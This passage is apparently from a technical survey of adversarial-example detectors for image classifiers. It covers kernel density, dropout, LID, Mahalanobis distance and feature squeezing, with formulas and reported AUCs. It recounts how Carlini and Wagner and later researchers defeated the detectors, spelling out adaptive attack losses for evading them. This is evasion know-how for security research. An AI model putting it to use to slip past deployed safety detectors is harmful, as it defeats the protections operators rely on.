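The bandwidth σ sets how close a training image must be to contribute much to the sum. A training image at distance σ contributes e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, and one at distance 3σ contributes e⁻⁹ ≈ 0.0001. An image that the network classifies as a 5 but that lies far from the training 5s therefore gets a low density and looks suspicious. The exponent must be negative, but at least one widely read version of the formula omits the minus sign, which would give the most isolated images the highest densities.

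Feinman and colleagues tracked some MNIST digits through the steps of the basic iterative method. The density under the true class fell, the density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed at about the step where the label changed. An image that ends up very close to the wrong class's surface can therefore have an ordinary density, so the researchers added a second measure.

**Dropout uncertainty** uses a training technique that switches off a random selection of units at each step. Dropout normally stops once training ends. Here the defender leaves it on and runs the same image through the network T = 50 times, each time with different units missing. If ŷᵢ is the output of run i, the uncertainty for each class is the variance of the outputs,

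U(x) = (1/T) · Σᵢ ŷᵢ² − ( (1/T) · Σᵢ ŷᵢ )²,

and the detector averages it over the classes. If a class gets a probability of 0.9 in every run, its variance is 0. If it gets 0.9 in half the runs and 0.1 in the other half, the variance is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16. The idea is that an adversarial example depends on a particular combination of units, so removing some of them should make the prediction waver.

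Feinman and colleagues combined the two measures using logistic regression, which learns a weight for each. Across all their attacks, the combined detector had an AUC of 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The hardest case was FGSM on CIFAR-10, where the AUC was 72.2%. The ordinary inputs in this test included images with random noise of the same size as the attacks, so a detector that only picked up noise would have scored poorly.

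The uncertainty measure has a serious flaw, visible in the paper's own results. The paper tested two versions of the basic iterative method on CIFAR-10. The first stopped as soon as the label changed, and it raised the uncertainty of 83.4% of images. The second continued well past that point and raised it for only 4.0%. The longer attack pushed the images so far into the wrong class that the network, with or without units dropped out, was more certain about them than about the clean originals. Kernel density still worked, falling for 98.8% of the images, which kept the combined AUC high.

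### Local intrinsic dimensionality

*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) showed that two points can have the same density even when their neighbours are arranged differently. In the paper's illustration, a clean point and an adversarial point each have 50 nearby neighbours and a kernel density of 0.92, but the clean point's neighbours lie roughly along a line, while the adversarial point's neighbours spread in several directions.

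Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) expresses this as a number. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle multiplies the area inside it by 2² = 4, and in ordinary space, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 2³ = 8. The exponent is the dimension. With data points in place of area or volume, the dimension around an input shows in how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. Ma and colleagues estimate it from the distances r₁ to r_k to the k nearest clean examples, with r_k the largest:

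LID(x) = − ( (1/k) · Σᵢ ln(rᵢ / r_k) )⁻¹.

If an image's four nearest neighbours are at distances 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the estimated local dimension is about 1.7. If the distances are 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1, the estimate is about 10.5, because almost all the neighbours lie near the outer edge, as they do in a space of many dimensions. Clean images should have low values because they lie on a surface with few dimensions. An attack can change every pixel independently, so it should move the image into a region with far more dimensions, where its nearest neighbours come from several parts of the surface.

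The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) detector draws a random batch of 100 clean training images and uses the 20 or 30 nearest to the input in each layer to estimate that layer's LID. A logistic regression trained on clean, noisy and attacked images combines the estimates. Against a Carlini-Wagner attack, the detector's AUC was 99.2% on MNIST, 98.9% on CIFAR-10 and 97.6% on SVHN. A detector combining density and dropout uncertainty scored 95.4%, 93.8% and 90.7% on the same images. The LID detector was weaker against FGSM on CIFAR-10, with an AUC of 82.4%.

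### Distance from the class averages

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the search for neighbours with a summary of each class. For one layer of the network, let f(x) be the list of activations, μ_c the average list for training images of class c, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary around their class averages and how they vary together. The score is

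M(x) = max_c [ −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) ],

which is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average. A low score is suspicious.

This distance scales each deviation by how much that activation normally varies. If two unrelated activations have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 from the average adds 5²/1² = 25 to the squared distance when it occurs in the first, but only 5²/10² = 0.25 when it occurs in the second. It would add 25 to the squared Euclidean distance in either case.

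The formula assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Lee and colleagues support this by assigning test images to the class with the nearest average, which was about as accurate as using the network's softmax output. This is good evidence that the assumption holds for clean images, but the assumption does not cover where attacked images will fall.

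Two additions improve the score. The detector first changes the input slightly in the direction that raises M. This step is much like FGSM in reverse, and it tends to separate normal and abnormal inputs further. The detector also computes a score at several layers and takes a weighted sum. A logistic regression learns the weights from clean and attacked images, so this detector, too, needs examples of attacks.

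The researchers compared it with two earlier detectors on CIFAR-10, using a 34-layer residual network. The table below gives the AUCs. For the first set of columns, they trained each detector on the same attack they tested it on. For the second set, they trained each detector only on FGSM images.

| Detector | Iterative, same attack | DeepFool, same attack | Carlini-Wagner, same attack | Iterative, FGSM only | DeepFool, FGSM only | Carlini-Wagner, FGSM only |
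|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density and top class probability | 82.3% | 81.1% | 55.9% | 16.2% | 76.8% | 56.3% |
| LID | 96.3% | 88.5% | 82.2% | 95.4% | 71.9% | 77.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.6% | 91.6% | 95.8% | 98.9% | 78.1% | 93.9% |

The Mahalanobis detector performed best in every comparison, and training it only on FGSM reduced its performance little, except against DeepFool. The paper's introduction presents the 95.8% as the share of Carlini-Wagner attacks caught while the detector accepts 95% of clean images, but the results table lists it as an AUC. An AUC of 95.8% can correspond to a considerably lower detection rate at that threshold.

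LID scored 82.2% here against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, but 98.9% in the test by Ma and colleagues on the same dataset. The networks differed, and the attack settings probably did too. The gap of almost 17 points is larger than most of the improvements that papers in this area report.

### Feature squeezing

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) proposes checking whether the prediction stays the same after a harmless change to the image, which none of the methods above does. An image contains more detail than a classifier needs, and much of an attack lies in the excess. Removing some of it should hardly affect the prediction for a clean image but may undo an attack.

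Xu and colleagues used three kinds of squeezer. The first reduces the number of shades per colour. For i bits, it multiplies each pixel value by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds to a whole number and divides by the same number. With one bit, every pixel becomes 0 or 1, so an attack that raises a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4 has no effect because both values round to 0. The second squeezer replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, which removes isolated bright or dark spots. The third averages similar patches from different parts of the image. If g(x) is the list of class probabilities, the score for one squeezer is the sum of the absolute differences between g(x) and g(x_squeezed), which lies between 0 and 2. The detector keeps the highest of the squeezers' scores.

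Here is the whole procedure with invented numbers, for a classifier with the classes cat, dog and ship and a detector with two squeezers.

1. **Set the threshold.** The developer scores 1,000 clean images and finds that 50 of them score above 1.10. A threshold of 1.10 therefore gives a false positive rate of 5% on this data. No attacked images are necessary.
2. **Score a clean cat.** The classifier outputs (0.90, 0.08, 0.02). With fewer colours, the output is (0.86, 0.11, 0.03), and the score is 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.08. After median smoothing, it is (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), with a score of 0.20 + 0.17 + 0.03 = 0.40. The higher score, 0.40, is below 1.10, so the system accepts the image and returns "cat".
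3. **Score an attacked cat.** The classifier outputs (0.05, 0.93, 0.02), a confident "dog". With fewer colours, it outputs (0.30, 0.66, 0.04), for a score of 0.54. Smoothing largely removes the attack and gives (0.81, 0.16, 0.03), for a score of 0.76 + 0.77 + 0.01 = 1.54. This exceeds 1.10, so the system rejects the image.
4. **Score an attack that survives smoothing.** If the output after smoothing were (0.22, 0.75, 0.03), that score would be only 0.36. The higher of the two scores would be 0.54, and the system would accept the image as a dog.

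A squeezer that damages clean images makes a poor detector because it forces the threshold up. When Xu and colleagues cut CIFAR-10 images to one bit per colour channel, predictions for clean images changed so much that the threshold had to be 1.9997 out of a possible 2, and the detector caught 1.3% of attacks.

The best combinations of squeezers used a threshold of 0.0029 on MNIST, 1.14 on CIFAR-10 and 1.21 on ImageNet. With false positive rates of around 5%, they caught 98.2%, 84.5% and 85.9% of successful attacks. Detection rates varied widely by attack. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught every Carlini-Wagner L2 image, but only 55% of those from the basic iterative method and 21% of those from FGSM. Smoothing restored the correct label for 83% to 88% of Carlini-Wagner images, but for only 38% of FGSM ones. When the wrong label survives squeezing, the predictions before and after differ little,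 so the attack is harder to detect. The detection rates for single attacks are based on about 50 images or fewer, and the shares of restored labels on 100.

FGSM results also depend heavily on the dataset. The detector caught every successful FGSM image on MNIST but only 43% on ImageNet. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, so rounding them to one bit undoes even fairly large changes.

### Reconstruction error

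MagNet, a defence by Meng and Chen, replaces the fixed squeezers with an autoencoder trained on clean images. The autoencoder should rebuild clean images well and unnatural ones badly, so the score is the reconstruction error ‖x − A(x)‖, where A(x) is the rebuilt image.

This score can miss small attacks. If the autoencoder typically misses each pixel of a clean image by 0.05, and the attacker changes each pixel by at most 8/255 (about 0.03), the attack is smaller than the normal error and may not stand out. MagNet therefore also compares the classifier's predictions for the original and rebuilt images. Xu and colleagues note that this comparison closely resembles feature squeezing but requires a trained filter.

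### Moving a detector to a new network

Detectors that use internal activations stop working when the owner replaces the classifier, because the new network produces different activations for the same image. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tried to transfer an existing detector to the new classifier instead of training another one.

One detector learns how the stages of a network relate to one another on clean and attacked images. It takes the output of four stages and condenses each into a list of 128 numbers, called a node. It compares the nodes in pairs by cosine similarity, which is high when two lists have similar proportions, and uses the similarities as weights when mixing information between nodes. After two rounds of mixing, a small network converts the nodes and their similarities into a single score.

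When the classifier changes, this part stays fixed. The developer trains only the layers that produce nodes from the new network, and a correction for each node:

ṽ = v_new + 0.1 · tanh( R(v_new, v_old) ).

Here v_new and v_old are the nodes that the new and old networks produce for the same image, and R is a small trained network. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the correction can shift each number by at most 0.1. The old network has to keep running alongside the new one, which adds a second classifier's computation to every prediction.

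Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested three network replacements, two between residual networks of different depths and one from a residual network to MobileNetV2, a compact design. They used CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 (another set of everyday photographs), with between 1% and 100% of the training data available for the new network. The adapted detector's average AUC was 87.7%, compared with 84.0% for a detector trained from scratch on the new network and 29.9% for the old detector without adaptation. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the adapted detector's accuracy was only 70.8%, compared with 66.5% for the one trained from scratch.

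Most of the gain comes from SVHN, where the transferred detector scored 93.8% and the one trained from scratch scored 81.9%. On CIFAR-10 the difference was under two points, and on STL-10 training from scratch was better on average, about 80% to 78%. Training from scratch also scored higher overall when only 1% of the data was available, 78.9% to 76.4%. This weakens the case for transfer, since scarce data is a main reason to reuse a detector.

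The attacks in these tests were designed both to fool the classifier and to lower the detector's score, a much more demanding standard than most of the original papers applied. They may still have been weak, because more steps should help an attacker evade the detector, yet the single-step attack gave the lowest AUC (83.6%) and a 100-step attack gave the highest (91.2%). A likely cause is the attack's objective, which adds the classifier's loss and a penalty for detection with equal weight. The classifier's loss can keep growing after the image is misclassified, so the extra steps in a long attack may increase that loss instead of helping the image evade the detector.

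### Known attacks and possible attacks

There is good evidence that known attacks leave a detectable trace. Detectors based on different quantities separate clean from attacked images on several datasets, and the tests with random noise show that they respond to more than the size of the change. But the known attacks tested were mostly a handful of standard methods aimed at the classifier alone. The Grosse, Feinman, Ma and Xu teams all generated some of their attacks with CleverHans, and Ma's team states that it kept the default parameters and did not look for the strongest settings.

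An adversarial example, by definition, has to receive a wrong label and stay within the perturbation budget. The definition does not require a low density, a high local dimension or a prediction that changes under smoothing, so it does not guarantee that every attack leaves such a trace.

Grosse and colleagues argue that adversarial examples must leave some trace, but their argument does not prove it. They reason that a classifier would label adversarial examples correctly if those examples followed the distribution it has learned. Since it mislabels them, the distributions must differ, and a suitable test with enough samples will find any difference. But classifiers also mislabel some clean test images, so a wrong label does not show that an input came from a different distribution. Even where the distributions do differ, the test may need an enormous number of samples, as the researchers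 acknowledge, and a detector has to judge one input at a time.

Some traces disappear when the attack changes. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found LID ineffective against adversarial examples built on a different network, so a plain transfer attack can be enough to evade it. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that stronger settings of existing attacks get past feature squeezing with little visible distortion. *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* (2020) reports that the clean and adversarial images of each label overlap in an ordinary classifier's internal representation, which makes them hard for a distance-based detector to distinguish. It proposes training the network to keep the two apart.

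An attacker can also remove the trace on purpose. Metzen and colleagues attacked their own detector by adding its gradient to the basic iterative method, so that each step moved the image towards both a wrong label and a low detection score. With a suitable balance between the two aims, the detector's accuracy fell almost to chance while the classifier's accuracy stayed below 30%. Retraining the detector against this attack brought its accuracy back above 70% for pixel changes of at most 1 on the 0 to 255 scale. Ma and colleagues attacked LID in a similar way and failed on at least 95.7% of images. But a failed attack does not prove that no undetected adversarial example exists, and Carlini and Wagner had already defeated ten detectors, including those of Grosse, Metzen and Feinman, with attacks better suited to each.

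## What happened when ten detectors met an informed attacker

In May 2017, Carlini and Wagner attacked ten recent detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them. Several had caught nearly every attack in their designers' own tests. In most cases, the images that got past the detectors still looked the same as the originals.

### What the attacker knows

The study distinguishes three attackers by how much they know about the detector:

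- **The unaware attacker** attacks the classifier alone and does not know that a detector exists.
- **The attacker with full knowledge** has the parameters of both the classifier and the detector, and designs an attack to get past both.
- **The attacker with partial knowledge** knows which scheme the defender uses and how the defender trained it, but has neither the detector's parameters nor the exact training data. Carlini and Wagner call this attacker "black-box", although someone who can only send inputs and read outputs knows far less.

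If an unaware attack succeeds, further testing adds little, because a better-informed attacker can use the same images. A detector that stops unaware attacks has passed only the easiest test, and most published detection rates come from that test.

Carlini and Wagner reason that if an attack with full knowledge fails, an attack with partial knowledge must fail too, since the attacker has less to work with. This holds for the best possible attack, but not for every attack. Grosse and colleagues point out that attacks built on a substitute model had already beaten defensive distillation, which only made the defended model's gradients useless to attackers. An attacker who had the model's parameters and relied on those gradients would have done worse than one who used a substitute.

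The partial-knowledge test matters when a detector stops the unaware attacker but not the fully informed one. The defender might then hope to stay safe by keeping the parameters secret, and the test measures how much that secrecy helps.

Carlini and Wagner assumed that a defender would accept wrongly flagging half of all clean images, and counted a detector as broken only if half of the adversarial images still got through. A real system would probably need a false positive rate well below 1%, and at that rate many more attacks would get through.

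### One function for the classifier and the detector

Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into a single classifier with one extra class, "adversarial", then ran their ordinary L2 attack on it to find inputs that got both a wrong label and a low detection score.

Let Z(x)ᵢ be the classifier's logit for class i, and let D(x) be the detector's raw output, which is positive when the detector judges the image adversarial. The merged function G keeps the N original logits and adds one more:

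G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for i = 1, …, N

G(x)_adv = (1 + D(x)) · maxᵢ Z(x)ᵢ

Suppose an attacked image of a cat has logits of 4 for cat, 7 for dog and 2 for ship, and the detector's output is 0.5. The extra logit is (1 + 0.5) × 7 = 10.5, the largest of the four, so the merged classifier labels the image "adversarial". The attacker wants the label "dog", so the attack's penalty is 10.5 − 7 = 3.5, and the search changes the image to reduce it. If the detector's output drops to −0.2, the extra logit becomes (1 − 0.2) × 7 = 5.6. "Dog" now has the largest logit, so the penalty is zero and the detector accepts the mislabelled image.

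The formula multiplies the detector's output by the largest logit to keep all the entries on a similar scale. Otherwise the penalty could vary by several orders of magnitude during the search, and no single value of the attack's constant c would work throughout. The formula works only if the largest logit is positive. If the largest logit were −2, a detector output of 0.5 would give an entry of −3, which is lower than −2, so the merged classifier would accept an image that the detector flags.

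ART's wrapper for joining a classifier to a detector is built on the same idea.

### Detectors trained on attacks

Three of the ten detectors were neural networks trained to recognise attacked images. To test them fairly, Carlini and Wagner trained them on images from the L2 attack, which was much stronger than the attacks most of the designers had used.

Grosse's detector adds an eleventh class to an MNIST classifier. Against the unaware attacker, it flagged 98.5% of the attacked digits and correctly classified half of the rest. It also recognised targeted attacks after training on untargeted ones, and high-confidence images after training on low-confidence ones.

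The attacker with full knowledge succeeded every time. Grosse's network already has an "adversarial" class, so Carlini and Wagner did not need to merge a classifier with a detector. They kept the detector, attack algorithm and test digits from the earlier experiment, but attacked the defended network instead of the original. The mean L2 distortion, which is the average distance between an original image and its adversarial version, rose from 2.05 to 2.26. Spread evenly over all 784 pixels, that would be an increase from about 0.07 to 0.08 per pixel.

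Gong and others built a similar detector, a separate network that classifies images as clean or attacked. It flagged 98% of attacks made without knowledge of the detector, but the attack on the merged function evaded it every time, with a mean distortion of 2.31.

The detector by Metzen and others, which reads a classifier's inner layers, had trouble even with the unaware attacker. On CIFAR-10 it recognised 99% of images from simple attacks such as FGSM. Against the L2 attack it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images. Larger detectors, detectors on other layers and combinations of detectors did little better. With full knowledge, the attacker fooled both the classifier and the detector at a mean distortion of 0.227, compared with 0.169 to fool the classifier alone. That is 34% more, but spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, a distortion of 0.227 changes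 each value by about one step on a scale from 0 to 255.

Carlini and Wagner judged that detectors using a second neural network were the least effective of the schemes they tested. The second network is open to the same kind of attack as the first, and gradient descent can fool both together almost as easily as one.

### The blank border of MNIST

Several detectors used principal component analysis, which describes each image as the average image plus some amount, or coefficient, of each of a set of components. The first component is the pattern of pixel changes along which the images in a dataset differ most. Each later component accounts for the most remaining variation while staying at right angles to all the earlier ones. MNIST images have 784 pixels and therefore 784 components, and the last of these describe variation that hardly ever occurs in the data.

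Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, found that adversarial images had unusually large coefficients for these last components. Their detector divides each coefficient by its standard deviation in the training data, a step called whitening, and then measures the variance of the late ones, from the 700th onwards on MNIST. On FGSM images it had an AUC of 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and every FGSM digit was more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average. On images from an iterative attack, the AUC was 100% on MNIST and about 92% to 93% on the other two datasets.

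Carlini and Wagner traced the figure of ten billion standard deviations to the black border around MNIST digits. The top two rows of pixels and the two columns at each side are black in 99.9% of images. The last 74 components consist almost entirely of these border pixels. Together, these components account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training set, which is rounding error.

Whitening greatly magnifies changes along components that barely vary on clean digits. If a component has a standard deviation of one millionth on clean digits, a change of 0.04 along it amounts to 40,000 standard deviations. FGSM changes every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the full budget, including border pixels, so the detector was picking up grey specks in the border. When Carlini and Wagner looked only at the first 710 components, most of the difference between clean and attacked digits disappeared.

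Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference on CIFAR-10, whose images have no blank border. This contradicts Hendrycks and Gimpel's high scores on the same dataset, and the size of the changes probably explains much of the gap. An FGSM step of 10/255 on all 3,072 values has an L2 length of about 2.2, roughly thirteen times the mean distortion of Carlini and Wagner's attack on their CIFAR-10 classifier.

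Hendrycks and Gimpel had tried an adaptive attack, adding a term to its loss that kept the variance of the late coefficients within one standard deviation of the clean average. Under this constraint, the attack found no adversarial digits on MNIST and failed for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images. They concluded that evading the detector appeared difficult but warned that future attacks might bypass it completely.

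Carlini and Wagner let the attack change only the first k components. The late coefficients then keep their original values, so the detector has no change to measure. In their slides, they describe the attack as modifying only regions that normal images also use, and they stress the need to distinguish the artefacts of one attack from the intrinsic properties of adversarial examples.

A related defence by Bhagoji and others gives the classifier only the first few components, to stop an attacker from using the rest. The study counts it among the ten detectors, although it does not flag anything. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 such classifiers, keeping between 9 and 784 components. The best kept 25 and needed nearly three times as much distortion to fool as the one that kept all 784. But all 26 had to use a fully connected design, in which every unit reads the whole input, and this design is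 easy to attack. An ordinary convolutional network, which looks for local patterns in the image, was more accurate and harder to fool even without a defence. Restricting a convolutional network to the first few components did not make it more robust.

Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, had already seen the weakness of this kind of signal. They applied principal component analysis to a late layer of an ImageNet classifier and found that some adversarial images had coefficients 5 or 10 standard deviations from the average in the last components. A detector based on these coefficients was more than 99% accurate. They abandoned it because the last components hardly affect the classifier's answer, so an attacker who knew of the detector could bring the coefficients back to normal and still get the wrong label.

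### Hidden layers and blurring

Li and Li instead collected the average size of the coefficients, the extreme values and three percentiles from each of the classifier's convolutional layers. The detector runs a series of simple classifiers on these statistics, one per layer. It accepts an image as clean as soon as one of them classifies it as normal, and otherwise passes it to the next. This detector was about 91% accurate on VGG-16, a standard ImageNet network. Li and Li expected it to resist gradient-based attacks because statistics such as percentiles have no usable gradients.

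Carlini and Wagner evaded the detector without using its gradients. Their attack was not designed to evade it, and they had even trained the detector on images from the same attack. The detector caught 62% of attacked MNIST digits with a false positive rate of 37%, and 56% of attacked CIFAR-10 images with a false positive rate of 40%.

Their figures for the whole series of classifiers are harder to accept. On MNIST, they report that it rejected more than 92% of clean images and caught only 8% of adversarial ones. They describe a system that accepts an image only if every stage accepts it, which is the reverse of Li and Li's rule, but neither rule could produce both figures. A single stage apparently caught 62% of adversarial images with a 37% false positive rate. Adding stages could not lower the detection rate under the rule they describe, and could not raise the false positive rate under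 Li and Li's. The results for the whole series probably contain a mistake, though the single-stage results are bad enough to rule the detector out.

The same paper proposed blurring an image before classifying it, by replacing each pixel with the average of a 3 × 3 square. This raised the share of attacked ImageNet pictures with the correct label among the network's top five guesses from almost zero to 73%, compared with 86.5% for the original pictures. Li and Li called the experiment "overly simplistic" and offered it mainly as evidence of how fragile the attacks were.

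Blurring works fairly well against an attacker who does not know about it. In Carlini and Wagner's test, it undid 80% of low-confidence attacks, and such an attacker needed three times the distortion to keep the wrong label after blurring. But the blur averages over small squares, which is the same operation as a convolutional layer with fixed weights, so an attacker who knows about it can add it to the front of the network and compute gradients through it as usual. When Carlini and Wagner did this, the mean distortion was no higher than for the undefended network.

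### The batch test and its repair

Grosse and colleagues' batch test uses the maximum mean discrepancy between the batch and a set of clean images. To decide whether the discrepancy is suspiciously large, the defender pools the two sets, splits the pool at random many times, and checks how often a random split gives a value at least as large. Carlini and Wagner used 1,000 splits.

The test had easily detected batches of 50 FGSM digits, but it failed on 100 digits from the L2 attack. On CIFAR-10 it failed even when the batch contained attacked versions of all 10,000 test images. Carlini and Wagner were not surprised, because the test compares raw pixel values and the attack barely changes them.

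Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, reproduced this failure on CIFAR-10 with six attacks and traced it to the test's kernel, the function that measures how similar two images are. The earlier researchers had used a standard, untuned Gaussian kernel on the pixels. Gao and colleagues applied a kernel to the classifier's internal features, tuned it to detect as many attacks as possible, and found that the test could distinguish attacked batches from clean ones. They also corrected the calculation for batches in which several adversarial images come from the same original, because such images are not independent and ordinary random splits then produce too many false alarms.

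The repaired test still needs large batches. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured its detection rate at 91% for batches of 100 adversarial images, 78% for 50 and 59% for 20. They replaced the mean discrepancy with two other statistics, one for how widely the features spread and one for how they respond to random noise. With these, they detected nearly every batch of 10 at ε = 4/255, and they report that the method also withstood an adaptive attack they designed. Like Grosse's test, theirs can flag harmless changes and cannot identify which images were attacked. But it does support Grosse's original claim, which the 2017 result had seemed to refute, that attacked images as a group differ from clean ones.

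### Kernel density

Feinman's kernel density detector flags images whose internal representation lies far from the training images of the predicted class. On CIFAR-10 it failed against the unaware attacker. For 80% of test images, the adversarial version had a higher density than the original, so it looked more natural by this measure. On the same dataset, however, Feinman and colleagues had found that a long run of the basic iterative method lowered the density of nearly every image. Differences between the networks may explain part of this, but the choice of attack clearly matters a great deal.

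On MNIST, the detector did catch the L2 attack, so Carlini and Wagner wrote an adaptive one. They added a second penalty to the loss:

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ( f(x′) + g(x′) ), with g(x′) = max( −ln K(x′) − τ, 0 )

Here f is the usual penalty for missing the target class, K is the kernel density, and τ is the median of −ln K over the training images. The penalty g is positive when the altered image's density is below that of a typical training image, and zero otherwise. If a typical density is 0.5 and the altered digit has 0.05, g is 3.0 − 0.7 = 2.3, and the search moves the digit towards regions of higher density.

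They ran the attack in two phases, which allowed a different value of c for each. They first found an ordinary adversarial digit, then used it as the starting point for a search that also raised the density. To save time, they calculated the density from 100 randomly chosen training images instead of the whole set.

The attack worked on MNIST, but the mean distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.81, at which point people begin to notice that something is wrong with the digits. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why the detector worked so much better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

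### Dropout and the loss that failed

Feinman's other detector leaves dropout on, so each run drops random units, and flags an image if the outputs disagree. Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs. On MNIST, the detector caught 96% of FGSM and saliency map images with a false positive rate below 1%, and 75% of high-confidence images from the L2 attack.

They first tried the merged function again, replacing the detector's output with the disagreement between runs. This rarely produced an image that fooled both the classifier and the detector. The detector calculates disagreement from probabilities, not logits, so the flatness of softmax again left no value of c that worked.

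The second attempt ignored the disagreement score. Carlini and Wagner drew K random patterns of missing units, which gave them K fixed networks, and added up the ordinary attack penalty over all of them:

f′(x′) = f₁(x′) + f₂(x′) + … + f_K(x′)

This sum reaches its minimum only when all K networks give the target label. If K is large enough, a new random pattern will very probably give the same label too. The runs then agree, so the detector measures low uncertainty. The attacker never has to compute a gradient of the detection score.

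This attack succeeded on 98% of images. On MNIST, the mean distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.68. On CIFAR-10, the increase was about five times according to the final version of the study, but only 95% according to a table in the first version. Five times the distortion that Metzen's undefended classifier required would still change each colour value by only about 4 steps out of 255, and the altered CIFAR-10 images were often indistinguishable from the originals.

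Someone who stopped after the first loss could have honestly reported that dropout had survived an adaptive attack by an opponent with full knowledge. Hendrycks and Gimpel had done much the same with their component detector.

Carlini and Wagner nevertheless considered randomness the most effective defence they tested on MNIST. An attacker who cannot predict which units will be missing must find an image that fools many slightly different networks, which is about as hard as making an attack transfer to an unknown model.

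### Attacks without the detector's parameters

In most of the partial-knowledge tests, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half. The defender trained on one half. The attacker trained a copy of the same scheme on the other half, attacked that copy, and sent the resulting images to the defender. The table gives the mean L2 distortion for the five detectors that stopped at least some attacks by attackers unaware of the detector and forced informed attackers to distort images more.

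| Detector | Dataset | No detector | Full knowledge | Partial knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 5.3 |
| Second network (Gong and others) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | Same result as for the extra class |
| Inner-layer network (Metzen and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | About 0.29 |
| Kernel density (Feinman and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 3.81 |
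| Dropout (Feinman and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 4.23 |

The attacks on the extra class, the inner-layer network and dropout succeeded 98% of the time at the distortions in the last column. For the extra class, the increase to 5.3 came almost entirely from hiding the parameters. A transfer attack on an MNIST classifier with no detector needed a mean distortion of 5.1 for the same success rate, compared with 2.05 when the attacker knew the parameters. Adding the detector raised the required distortion by only another 4%.

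Keeping the kernel density detector secret did not help the defender. The defender used 95% of the training data and the attacker estimated the density from the remaining 5%, yet the attack needed no extra distortion. The attack on dropout also transferred easily, because it already had to work on many different networks. It succeeded 90% of the time before any increase in distortion.

Grosse and colleagues had run a similar test on the extra class and reached the opposite conclusion. Their attacker trained a substitute model with the same extra class on the same data as the defender, and so knew more than Carlini and Wagner's attacker. Yet only about 6.7% of the saliency map images fooled the defended network. The two tests differed mainly in the attack. Grosse and colleagues used FGSM and the saliency map method, while Carlini and Wagner used high-confidence images from their L2 attack.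 In a footnote to their paper, Grosse and colleagues now concede that the approach is vulnerable to optimisation-based attacks, but note that these take more computation.

### Limits of the study

All the experiments used MNIST or CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner left out ImageNet, arguing that its classifiers are easier to fool. Changing the lowest bit of each pixel is enough, whereas CIFAR-10 needs about three times as much distortion and MNIST ten times. This argument is reasonable for classifiers, but it doesn't directly show that a detector will do worse on larger images. This gap matters most for Li and Li's layer-statistics detector, which they had tested only on ImageNet networks.

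Carlini and Wagner also rebuilt some of the defences, including Grosse's, whose source code they could not obtain. A poor copy would be easier to beat than the original, so they checked that their versions of several detectors caught the simple attacks, as the original papers reported. The risk of a poor copy is greatest for Metzen's detector, which they found very hard to train, and its 28% false positive rate may partly reflect that difficulty. They have released their code under a BSD licence on the page *Breaking Neural Network Detection Schemes*, so others can check the attacks.

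The attacks were mostly targeted and always measured distance by L2. An attacker who accepts any wrong label has an easier task and would need less distortion, so the use of targeted attacks did not put the detectors at a disadvantage. Relying on L2 is a limitation, because a detector might increase the distortion an attack needs by more under another distance.

Mean distortion can also hide a benefit to the defender, because an attack that always succeeds when changes can be any size may fail when their size is limited. Kernel density raised the mean on MNIST from 2.05 to 3.81, so it would probably have stopped many attacks limited to an L2 distance of 3. The detectors that learned from attacks raised the MNIST mean by less than 0.3, so any such benefit was probably small.

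## Later detectors and stronger attacks

By 2020, nearly every new defence came with a test against an adaptive attack, which had been rare in 2017. Most of the new detectors still failed when other researchers attacked them, because their designers' own attacks had been too weak. The detectors that remain unbroken are mostly recent, and only their designers seem to have attacked them.

### Thirteen defences and their own tests

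In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and got past all of them using existing techniques. Most of the defences added nothing to the robustness of the models they protected. Twelve of the thirteen design teams confirmed the results, and the other did not reply.

Five of the thirteen flag or reject inputs. Three of these show different ways in which an honest adaptive test can miss a weakness.

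**The Odds Are Odd**, by Roth and others, adds random noise to an image and compares the classifier's logits before and after. Noise should hardly change a clean image's logits but should change an adversarial image's considerably. Roth and others tested the detector with standard attacks, averaging over the noise, but such attacks rarely produce images that respond to noise as clean ones do. A Carlini-Wagner image lies just across the boundary between classes, so noise changes its logits too much, while a PGD image usually lies so deep inside the wrong class that noise changes them too little.

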